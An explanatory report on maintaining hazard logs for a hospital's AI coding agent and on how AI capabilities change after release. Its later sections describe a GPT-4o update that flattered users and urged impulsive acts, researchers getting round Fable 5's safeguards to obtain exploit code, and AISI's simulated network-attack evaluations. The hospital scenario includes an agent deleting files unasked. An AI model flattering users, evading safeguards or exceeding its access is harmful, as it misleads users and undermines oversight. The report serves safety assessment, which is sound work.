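The assessor accepts the first ground after inspecting the account settings, but finds a fault in the second. The hospital ran the first 300 of its 600 test repairs with scaffold version 1.7, and the entry covers version 1.8, so only the other 300 are evidence about the system in use. By the same calculation as for 600 repairs, 300 clean results can't rule out one unwanted change per 100 repairs, or two a week at the hospital's rate.

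That rate is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower, but the limit is much too high to call the event not credible. Engineers read every script before release, but the approval records for 50 releases show only that they signed, not that they would notice a harmful script. If they caught nine in ten, a harmful script could still reach live data as often as every five weeks. The hospital could measure how many they catch by planting harmful scripts among the real ones.

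The manager therefore changes the second ground to "risk accepted". The reviewers had rated a fatal dose as improbable with the measures in place. They now raise the likelihood to remote, which moves the risk from Medium to Serious on the American matrix. The hospital isn't bound by the American rules, but it borrows the principle and sends the decision to its medical director instead of the head of pharmacy software. The chief pharmacist agrees on behalf of the users.

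| Field | Closure record for H-07 |
|---|---|
| Status | Closed, 3 July |
| Configuration | Model version 3.1; scaffold version 1.8; two hours of computing per repair; tools as in the entry; safeguards M-21 to M-25 |
| Ground 1: controlled | The agent has no write access to production data. Evidence: E-40, and the assessor's inspection of the account settings on 1 July |
| Ground 2: risk accepted | 300 test tasks produced no change outside the assigned repair. Evidence: the second half of E-42 |
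| Remaining risk | A-02, fatal dose: remote. A-05, missed medicine: remote |
| Assumptions | AS-09 to AS-12, each with a member of staff who must confirm that it still holds |
| Decision | Medical director accepted the risk; chief pharmacist agreed; log administrator changed the status |

The assumptions have owners because Abbott Risk Consulting wants projects to track assumptions, as well as hazards, to closure and to replace assumptions with confirmed facts where possible. The head of pharmacy software can confirm from the staff rota that engineers have time to read the scripts (AS-10), but nobody can confirm in July that the test repairs resemble the ones pharmacists will request in December (AS-11).

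The first ground is much stronger than the second because it rests on access permissions, which hold however capable the model is. The second depends on how one model, run through one scaffold, behaved in 300 tasks that the hospital chose itself. The medical director may reasonably accept that risk, given the engineers, the alarm and the backups, but the acceptance covers only the configuration in the record.

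## What should reopen a closed hazard, and what has happened when nothing did?

The hospital closed H-07 on 3 July for one version of the model and one version of the scaffold, under four assumptions. A closed hazard should be reopened when there is reason to doubt the grounds for closing it. Someone has to notice that something has changed and work out which entries relied on it.

### Events that call for an update

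In its hazard log procedure, the Ministry of Defence lists events after which a project should update its log. Abbott Risk Consulting has a similar list for railway projects.

| Event | Ministry of Defence | Abbott Risk Consulting |
|---|---|---|
| Someone identifies a hazard | Yes, or a potential accident, whether by analysis or because the design, procedures or operating environment changed | Yes |
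| An incident occurs | Yes, including during a test or demonstration | Yes, if it involves the system |
| New information comes to light | Yes, about known hazards, incidents or accidents | Yes, about any hazard |
| Someone analyses a hazard further | Not listed separately | Yes |
| The project agrees, implements or validates a measure | Not listed separately | Yes |
| Someone assigns, completes, cancels or transfers an action | Not listed separately | Yes |
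| Someone creates or reissues a safety document | Yes | Not listed separately |

Most of these events don't cast doubt on a closure. If the railway reissues the drawing of its platform lamps with a new number, only the number in the log needs to change. But if it replaces the lamps with dimmer ones, the gap is no longer controlled as recorded in the log.

Many changes weaken an old control without creating a new hazard, and the ministry's list can miss them because it counts a change to the design or procedures only when the change reveals a new hazard. If the railway halves its cleaning budget and the lamps get dirty, the gap is already in the log, so the event counts only as "further information" about a known hazard, and only if somebody connects the budget with the lamps. Elsewhere in the procedure, the ministry does ask projects to record changed hazards as well as added ones whenever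 they alter the system.

None of the railway handbook's four statuses means "reopened", so a platform gap that is reopened looks the same in a summary as one that nobody has dealt with. The handbook allows extra statuses, so a project could add one, keep the old closure record in the entry, and record when and why the hazard was reopened. It could then count reopened hazards by the reason they were closed. If most had been closed as "not credible", the team has probably been using that reason too freely.

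Event lists also miss slow changes. If passenger numbers at the old station grow by 3% a year, they rise by a third in ten years without any single event that staff would report. This is a reason for periodic reviews, which the UK Ministry of Defence wants for every hazard log. For risk assessments of workplaces and activities, the ministry's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026) sets the frequency of reviews in proportion to the risk. A similar rule would suit closed hazards, with yearly reviews of those that could kill and less frequent reviews of those that could cause only minor injuries.

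### Looking for evidence against a closure

The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to do engineering work capable of detecting counter-evidence, which is evidence that a system may not meet its safety requirements. A check is not capable of this if it would give the same result whether or not the requirement is met. For example, measuring the light on the platform at noon will give a high reading even if every lamp has failed.

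According to the ministry, counter-evidence can come from incidents, accidents, engineering work or changes in the operating environment. It adds that an accident in service may show that the original engineering and safety processes were not good enough, in which case other entries in the log may also be wrong. For example, if the railway finds that its light meter reads too high, it should reopen the entry for the gap at this station and every other hazard it closed with that meter.

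Some systems that act on their own behave unexpectedly by design, so the ministry wants someone to analyse each surprise and decide whether it is part of the design or counter-evidence. At the hospital, an engineer might notice that the coding agent has started deleting its temporary files after each repair, though nobody asked it to. No one has been harmed, but H-07 covers an agent deleting records outside its assigned repair, so the engineer should at least find out how the agent decides which files are temporary.

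Once a system is in service, the contractor must collect data on how and where people use it and what goes wrong, including near misses and human errors. It must then review the safety case for differences between predicted and actual operation, such as a risk to life much higher than estimated or use beyond the stated limits. The ministry requires analysis of both single events and longer-term trends. It calls automated logging vital because systems with machine learning may produce a great deal of data, and because it may not be obvious whether a system operating remotely has had an incident.

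Suppose the railway's director accepted the gap on an estimate of three bruised shins a year, and the station records five in the first six months. The estimate implies an average of 1.5 in that time, and at that rate five or more would occur by chance in only about one such period in 50, which is a good reason to reopen the hazard. Fatal accidents are too rare for this method, so for those the railway has to watch for earlier steps in the accident sequence, such as failed lamps and passengers who stumble.

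Abbott Risk Consulting advises projects to record the volume of use alongside the events, because five bruises among a thousand passengers is a much higher rate than five among a million. It also recommends investigating the root causes of an incident that hurt nobody if the same thing could hurt someone later. A supplier that can't collect the data itself should ask the organisations that use its product to do so. If an assumption behind a closure turns out to be false, the project should revise its risk estimate to match the facts and decide again whether the risk is acceptable.

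### Changes that people make to the system

A record of changes is useful only if the starting point is clear, so the Ministry of Defence requires a build state definition, or configuration, for each item a contractor delivers. If a contractor delivers 40 identical vehicles and an army workshop then fits ten of them with heavier armour, there are two configurations. A closed entry about vehicles rolling over on steep slopes may still hold for the 30 that were not modified.

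The contractor also needs a change control system for identifying and assessing how any change, planned or unplanned, affects safety. The heavier armour could be an unplanned change, if soldiers welded it on during a campaign. The contractor must update the hazard analysis in either case. It must monitor the changes it can see, agree with the ministry on how it will hear about changes, and warn the people affected if it finds an unwanted effect on safety. When it installs a change itself, it should plan, as far as is reasonably practicable, how to return to the previous configuration.

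The ministry accepts that the safety documents for a configuration need amending at once in principle, but that in practice someone has to weigh the cost of an update against the loss of accuracy without one. That loss could lead to a wrong estimate of risk. The ministry may itself refuse a change or limit how people use the equipment because of operational necessity. It notes that contractors with fast development cycles need to put more emphasis on managing change.

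A hazard may need reopening even if nobody has changed the system. The ministry asks contractors to look out for new technology because it may make a discarded design option practicable. Suppose a railway rejected a moving step that fills the platform gap because it cost two million pounds, and a manufacturer now sells one for fifty thousand. The gap and its lamps are the same as before, but the claim that the risk is ALARP may no longer be true. The railway can notice this easily if its log lists the measures it rejected and why. Contractors must also watch for changes in safety law.

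### Following a change through the argument

Once someone notices a change, they need to find everything that depended on the old state. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* sets out a method for this. It draws on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, who had trouble telling which changes mattered and what else each change affected. Often the assumptions behind a safety case weren't written down.

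Their five-step method relies on a diagram of the safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing such arguments. Each claim is a box, and lines join it to the smaller claims and evidence that support it. Other lines join claims to their context, meaning the assumptions, definitions and operating limits within which they hold.

1. Recognise that something in the world may challenge the safety case.
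2. Find the item in the diagram that it challenges, which will be a requirement, a piece of evidence or part of the context.
3. Follow the lines from that item to see which claims it could affect.
4. Decide how to repair the argument.
5. Carry out the repair, starting with the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.

Noticing that a closed hazard needs reopening can be the hardest step. Kelly and McDermid describe a buzzer in British train cabs that warns the driver about a signal. The safety argument assumes that drivers pay attention to it. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex, and the assumption becomes false even though the buzzer works as well as it did on the first day.

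In the third step, a challenge to a piece of evidence spreads upwards to the claim it supports, then to the claim above that, and so on. A challenge to the context also spreads downwards, because every smaller claim beneath the one it qualifies holds only in the same context. The resulting list is deliberately pessimistic, since it contains everything the change might affect. An engineer then decides which items it does affect. Kelly and McDermid suggest recording the reason for each "no impact" decision, so that later readers can see that someone considered the item.

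To repair a claim, an engineer can weaken the requirement if the result is still good enough, narrow the context (for example, by restricting how people may use the system), or find new supporting evidence. If none of these works, the project can't keep the claim. Each repair is also a change, so the engineer has to run it through the same steps in case it damages another part of the argument.

Kelly and McDermid give the example of a nuclear reactor's computer-based control system that must respond within 5 seconds. Both tests and an analysis of the program code support the claim that it does, and the analysis puts the worst case at 2.7 seconds. Engineers then find a flaw in the analysis tool, which removes the support for the 2.7-second figure and casts doubt on the claim that the system meets the 5-second limit. The tests still support that claim, and the measured times leave a margin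 below the limit. The engineers could accept the weaker argument for a while, but the best repair is to correct the tool and repeat the analysis. If the new result were 2.9 seconds, for example, they would reword the worst-case claim, and the 5-second requirement would be unaffected.

The margin and the second line of evidence both limited the damage, and Kelly and McDermid recommend building them into an argument from the start. For this to work, the margin must be larger than the error that later comes to light, and the two lines of evidence must not share a weakness, such as reliance on the same faulty tool.

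The method finds only the connections that someone has drawn. The diagram does not show where one piece of evidence depends on another, as when a calculation uses failure rates from an earlier study. A hazard log has the same limit, but its links between hazards, measures, evidence and assumptions are enough to carry out the third step.

### H-07 after an update

On 9 September the supplier of the hospital's coding agent releases scaffold version 1.9, and the hospital's servers install it overnight. The model is still version 3.1. To save engineers from copying data by hand, the new scaffold lets the agent use the account of the engineer who started the repair. Engineers' accounts can write to the live pharmacy database, so the agent now can too.

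The infrastructure manager, who owns the assumption that nobody gives the agent more passwords (AS-09), reads the release notes the next morning. She stops the agent, reopens H-07 and traces the change through the entry. She has to consider every item because the assumption that the scaffold stays as it was in the tests (AS-12) applies to the whole entry.

| Item | Effect of the change | Action |
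|---|---|---|
| SR-31, no means of writing to live data (M-21, E-40) | Broken. The account settings in E-40 are still correct, but the agent no longer uses that account | Give the agent its own account again and repeat the trial |
| SR-32, no script may change live data without approval (M-22, E-41) | Broken. Engineers still read scripts before release, but the agent can run a script without a release | None beyond the repair to SR-31 |
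| SR-33, changes stay within the assigned repair (M-23, E-42) | Unsupported. The 300 test repairs that counted used version 1.8 | Repeat the tests with version 1.9 |
| SR-34, staff can restore records within an hour (M-24, E-43) | No impact. Engineers' accounts cannot delete backups | Record the reason |
| SR-35, staff learn of changes to dose limits (M-25) | No impact. The alarm responds to a change from any account | Confirm with a trial change from an engineer's account, and record the result |
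| Ground 1, controlled | Unsupported until SR-31 holds again | Inspect the new settings |
| Ground 2, risk accepted | The medical director accepted a risk estimated for version 1.8 | New estimate and new decision |
| H-03, an engineer's own script alters live data | Measures unaffected, but the database may show the agent's changes under an engineer's name | Mark the night's records as unreliable |

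The approval requirement has failed because the agent now has another route to the database. The failure would be easy to overlook because all the approval records in E-41 are still accurate and engineers still read every script that reaches them. Someone who checked only whether the engineers were still doing their job would have left the measure unchanged.

The easiest fix is to go back to scaffold version 1.8. The closure of 3 July would then describe the system in use again, and the hospital could avoid repeating the 300 tests. Before H-07 is closed again, though, the database administrator has to compare the live records with the previous evening's backup. Going back would make the next repair as safe as before, but it would not correct a dose limit that the agent altered at two in the morning.

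### The work that links save

The hospital has traced one change through one entry. Suppose a larger organisation has 120 closed hazards, receives 12 updates a year, and uses the model through four scaffolds. Examining every entry after every update with every scaffold would take 5,760 examinations a year (120 × 12 × 4). At half an hour each, that is 2,880 hours, more than one person can work in a year.

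If the log links each entry to the components, evidence and assumptions it depends on, staff need to examine only the entries that depend on what changed. If these are 15% of the total, there are 18 to examine for each combination of update and scaffold, or 864 a year. That takes 432 hours, which is a part-time job. These figures are invented, but the ratio matters because an organisation that doesn't have time for 5,760 examinations may well end up doing none.

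The saving depends on good links. If the links miss one in ten of the affected entries, about 86 times a year an entry stays closed although something it relied on has changed. Missing links are worse than unnecessary ones. If the links flag twice as many entries as necessary, the 1,728 examinations a year are still less than a third of the full number.

The share of affected entries also depends on why the hazards were closed. If the organisation closed 60 of its 120 hazards based on tests of the model's behaviour, an update to the model's weights puts all 60 in doubt, and 12 such updates, each used with four scaffolds, require 2,880 examinations. Hazards closed because of access permissions, like the first ground for H-07, do not add to that number unless the permissions change.

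Researchers have tried to automate the tracing. In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed 65 publications from 2000 to 2020 and found 26 approaches to keeping a safety case up to date. They conclude that the existing approaches flag more items than a change affects. In industry, engineers still did the work by hand, which was expensive and led to mistakes.

Several of the tools use formal verification, a mathematical check that a design satisfies a stated property. These tools can detect when a new design no longer passes the check, but Cârlan and colleagues found that they don't help trace the effects of counter-evidence that the safety case never cited. This is a serious gap for reopening hazards, because an unexpected incident is that kind of evidence, and someone has to decide by hand which log entry it belongs to.

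### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Helmand, Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, it broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and no automatic extinguisher covered.

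The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry into the loss, and the government published his report as *The Nimrod Review*. Part of his task was to examine the aircraft's safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team. The research company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's summary, which describes hazard H73 in the log as a catastrophic fire involving the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air. BAE Systems had not assessed H73 properly and had left it both "Open" and "Unclassified". It left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified, but H73 was in both groups, so the two shares can't simply be added.

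An open entry truthfully records unfinished work, and a safety committee that sees it can demand that the work be finished. *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, a press report on the inquiry, quotes its finding that the company "deliberately did not disclose to its customer the scale of the hazards" in 2004. The project team and QinetiQ had no proper ground for signing off the safety case, because nobody had shown that the fire was controlled or not credible, or made an informed decision to accept the risk.

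The review also found that people were less suspicious because the Nimrod had flown successfully for 30 years, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. But that record is weak evidence about the risk of an accident that needs a fuel leak and a hot surface in the same place at the same time. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it applied its own procedures between 2001 and 2004, and apologised for them.

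A second chance to look at H73 came in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured aboard another Nimrod, XV227, which survived. The review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, judged that this should have been a "wake up call". The rupture was clear evidence against any claim that the ducts were safe, and H73 was the obvious entry to trace it to. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that nobody considered what the incident implied for the other Nimrods or for the safety case, and XV230 kept flying until it was lost 22 months later.

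People in the ministry treated incidents as isolated events, including fuel leaks on Harrier and Tornado aircraft that had relevant similarities to the Nimrod. In *XV230 Chapter 13* of his review, Haddon-Cave also criticises the failure to monitor trends in fuel leaks or analyse past duct failures. A mechanic can repair a single leak, but somebody has to count the leaks to notice a rise, which is information about H73.

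### The 737 MAX

Nimrod's safety case was poor from the beginning. On the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers had assessed the first version of a software function called MCAS, which Boeing later expanded. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added MCAS to lower the nose by turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

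In the original design, MCAS acted only in tight turns at high speed. It needed two signals, a steep angle between wing and airflow and a high force on the aircraft, and it could turn the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the tail has less effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped the second signal, so one faulty angle sensor could set MCAS off.

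Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and kept that rating when the function changed. The rating relied on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the simulator tests behind this assessment had not reproduced a sensor failure, which also sets off several other cockpit warnings.

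Boeing had evidence against the assumption before the aircraft entered service. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic. Official guidance assumed four seconds. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the aircraft, about the test result.

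The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff knew MCAS had been expanded, but key certification engineers said they did not. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a false reading from one sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

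A change control process that looked only for new components could have missed this, because the aircraft had a function called MCAS both before and after 2016. A log entry that properly recorded the configuration would have listed the speed range, the two signals and the limit of 0.6 degrees, and the redesign altered all three. Tracing from those facts leads to the assumption about pilots, who now had to counter four times as much movement, possibly more than once. Reopening the entry would have helped only if someone had then tested that assumption with a failed sensor and an ordinary crew, rather than signing off the old rating again.

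## How much can an AI model's capabilities change after release?

Boeing's engineers redesigned MCAS, so someone at the company knew the function had changed. The operator of an AI model may not notice a change so easily. Elicitation, the scaffold, the model itself, its safeguards and its users can all change after release. Some of the largest measured differences in capability come from models whose weights stayed the same.

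### More computation for the same weights

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much people can improve a model after its main training run. It expresses the improvement from a technique as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training computation to reach the same test score without the technique. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computation. The gain was therefore more than 20, and the fine-tuning took only about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

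Most of the techniques in the review had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Telling a model to work through a problem step by step needed no fine-tuning and had a gain above 9 on many tests, although each answer took about ten times as much computation. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and do not have high confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were also narrow. Learning to use a calculator improves a model's arithmetic, for example, whereas more training improves nearly everything. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into training, so users today can't get those gains again. The point about cost has held up better, since many organisations that can't afford to train a leading model can afford to improve one.

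Newer measurements vary how much computation a model may spend on a task. Computation is usually measured in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and an evaluator can stop a model once it has read and written a set number of them. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these limits for six models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released between May 2025 and March 2026. Most of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The models attempted five benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. When a model's working memory filled up, the model replaced the older part with a summary and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers to each task, and in half of the runs it learned after each submission whether the answer was right.

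| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain in points, with spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
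| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The spread in the top two rows is nearly as large as the gain, so some models improved a lot and others hardly at all. The researchers also used only 12 FrontierMath problems. The gains in software engineering are small partly because the comparison starts from the generous limits evaluators already allow on those benchmarks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

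HealthBench is an exception, because all six models had stopped improving by the usual limit of 16,000 tokens. Repeated attempts raised the scores, but only because the researchers counted the best answer. The models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a patient who read only the last answer would have seen less benefit.

Models gained 15.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam when they learned whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they did not. Some dangerous tasks provide this feedback automatically. A model can see whether a program it wrote to break into a computer works, but nobody can tell it immediately whether its medical advice was good. An engineer who tests a model with one attempt and a small budget is therefore most likely to underestimate it on tasks that provide immediate feedback.

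Models solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only when the token limit was 10 million or more. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that multiplying the limit by the same factor added a similar amount of progress each time, with no sign of levelling off.

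The computation a model needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to billions for a week's. A low limit on computation therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a tester can mistake running out of computation for a lack of ability. In the entry for H-07, the hospital limits the agent to two hours of computing per repair. If an administrator raised the limit to ten hours so that the agent could finish harder repairs, the weights and the scaffold would not change, but the results of the 300 test repairs would no longer apply to the system in use.

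### What the doubling times compare

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI mostly uses an 80% chance. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a time horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cybersecurity tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

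Time horizons have grown quickly from one model to the next. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the most capable models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software engineering horizons measured by METR, a research non-profit, or 4 months with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better on AISI's own tasks than either of AISI's trends predicted.

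These figures are uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have timed themselves on those six. Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also finds that the trend for models of the past year is about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

Each point on such a trend is a different model, so the doubling time doesn't measure how fast Sonnet 4.5 improves while a hospital is using it. It can help an operator judge what to expect from replacing Sonnet 4.5 with the latest model.

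For a model that isn't replaced, the effect of the token budget is more relevant, and it can be as large as the effect of a new model. AISI raised the limit for one recent model from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, and the model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. That sixfold rise is about 2.6 doublings, equivalent to about a year of progress between models at 4.7 months per doubling. For the most capable models, the same change raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

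The sixfold gain was already available at release to anyone willing to pay for the tokens. But as AISI points out, the cost per token is falling, so long runs that only a few organisations can afford at release may be affordable for many more a year later.

### The software around the model

AISI deliberately tests models with a simple scaffold and expects stronger scaffolds to raise success rates. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) has the clearest measurement of how much a scaffold can matter. ARC Prize is a non-profit that designs tests of general reasoning. Its ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, not just on how many games it finishes.

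ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, with two scaffolds and several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
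| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The scaffolds differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and compresses the earlier part of a conversation when the conversation gets too long. On the games Astra solved with both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort.

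ARC Prize considers only the Standard scores comparable across models. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide what to remember. The adapter relies on features that OpenAI built for its own models, so if Astra beat a competitor's model with it, it would be unclear how much of the lead came from the adapter. ARC Prize publishes both scores because it thinks the adapter scores measure something different, which is how well a model performs with the tools its provider designed for it.

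Some news reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

A person writing a hazard log needs the higher figure. Ranking models fairly requires a common scaffold, but users, including malicious ones, will choose whichever scaffold works best. If an engineer had tested Astra only with the Standard harness and recorded that it could not reliably do some task, the entry would have been wrong for every customer who used OpenAI's own settings.

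Both of Astra's scores date from the same day, so they show how much a scaffold can matter but not a rise after release. An experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol comes closer to showing one. People were already using Sol when OpenAI's staff investigated its poor scores on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the staff kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI measured this itself and sells the interface it recommends, but later results with Astra from ARC Prize, which does not sell models, point the same way.

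An agent can also build part of its own scaffold. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, fight and predict the guards' patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize saw no sign that it tried to leave its test environment. The hospital's assumption AS-09 is that nobody gives the coding agent more tools. Because the agent has a command line, it could write more tools itself while that assumption still held.

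### Updates that keep the name

Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) of Claude Mythos Preview, one after the other. AISI tested both on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack in which the attacker starts with a foothold and faces no active defenders. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the earlier checkpoint finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The newer one finished it in 6 of 10. AISI reports the same limit of 100 million tokens per attempt for both tests, so a higher token limit does not explain the difference.

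The gap between the two checkpoints might be due to chance. Together they succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If they were equally capable, any nine of the 20 attempts would be equally likely to succeed, and there are 167,960 ways to pick nine from 20. In 31,060 of them, or 18.5%, the earlier checkpoint gets three successes or fewer. A gap at least this large in the other direction is just as likely, so the total probability is about 37%. This calculation is called Fisher's exact test, and statisticians usually want a result below 5% before they rule out chance.

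Ten attempts are too few to estimate either checkpoint's success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

AISI also found that the newer checkpoint finished 3 of 10 attempts on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier checkpoint could not complete. Even if the earlier one also had ten attempts, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 21% of the time if the two were equally capable. Both results favour the newer checkpoint, and AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. That is plausible, but the results do not show how much better the newer checkpoint is.

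The Decoder reports that Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to its partners. A partner whose log listed the configuration as "Claude Mythos Preview" could not have told from the log which version the evidence described, because the name fitted both.

An update can also make a model behave worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with a new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version tried too hard to please users, not only flattering them but also endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that the model was behaving badly. They changed its instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

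Since May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates that changed GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. This update combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had kept the flattery in check. An engineer who checked each change separately could have found nothing wrong with any of them.

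The tests before release did not catch the new version's sycophancy. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. Users produced the evidence of the problem over a single weekend after the release.

AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks, so an operator who replaces a model with a better one can't assume that it will pass every test the old one passed.

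### New safeguards and new users

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. From the first day, a statement about what "the model" would do could therefore be true of one and false of the other.

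Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government's letter gave no specific details, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), so the public explanation comes from Anthropic.

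The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models it tested, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If so, the report revealed a weakness in the safeguards but no ability unique to the stronger model. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

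The safeguards and what people knew about them changed in those three weeks, but the weights didn't. If someone had closed a hazard on 9 June because they expected Fable 5 to refuse this kind of request, they would have needed to review it on 12 June.

Developers can also loosen safeguards after release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, because the company's assessments showed that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. On 7 August Anthropic retrained the classifier to let through many more harmless questions, such as those about symptoms and laboratory results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of questions diverted by about 85% in the company's own tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to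 the weaker model. Vetted life scientists can apply for access to some Claude models with more permissive safeguards.

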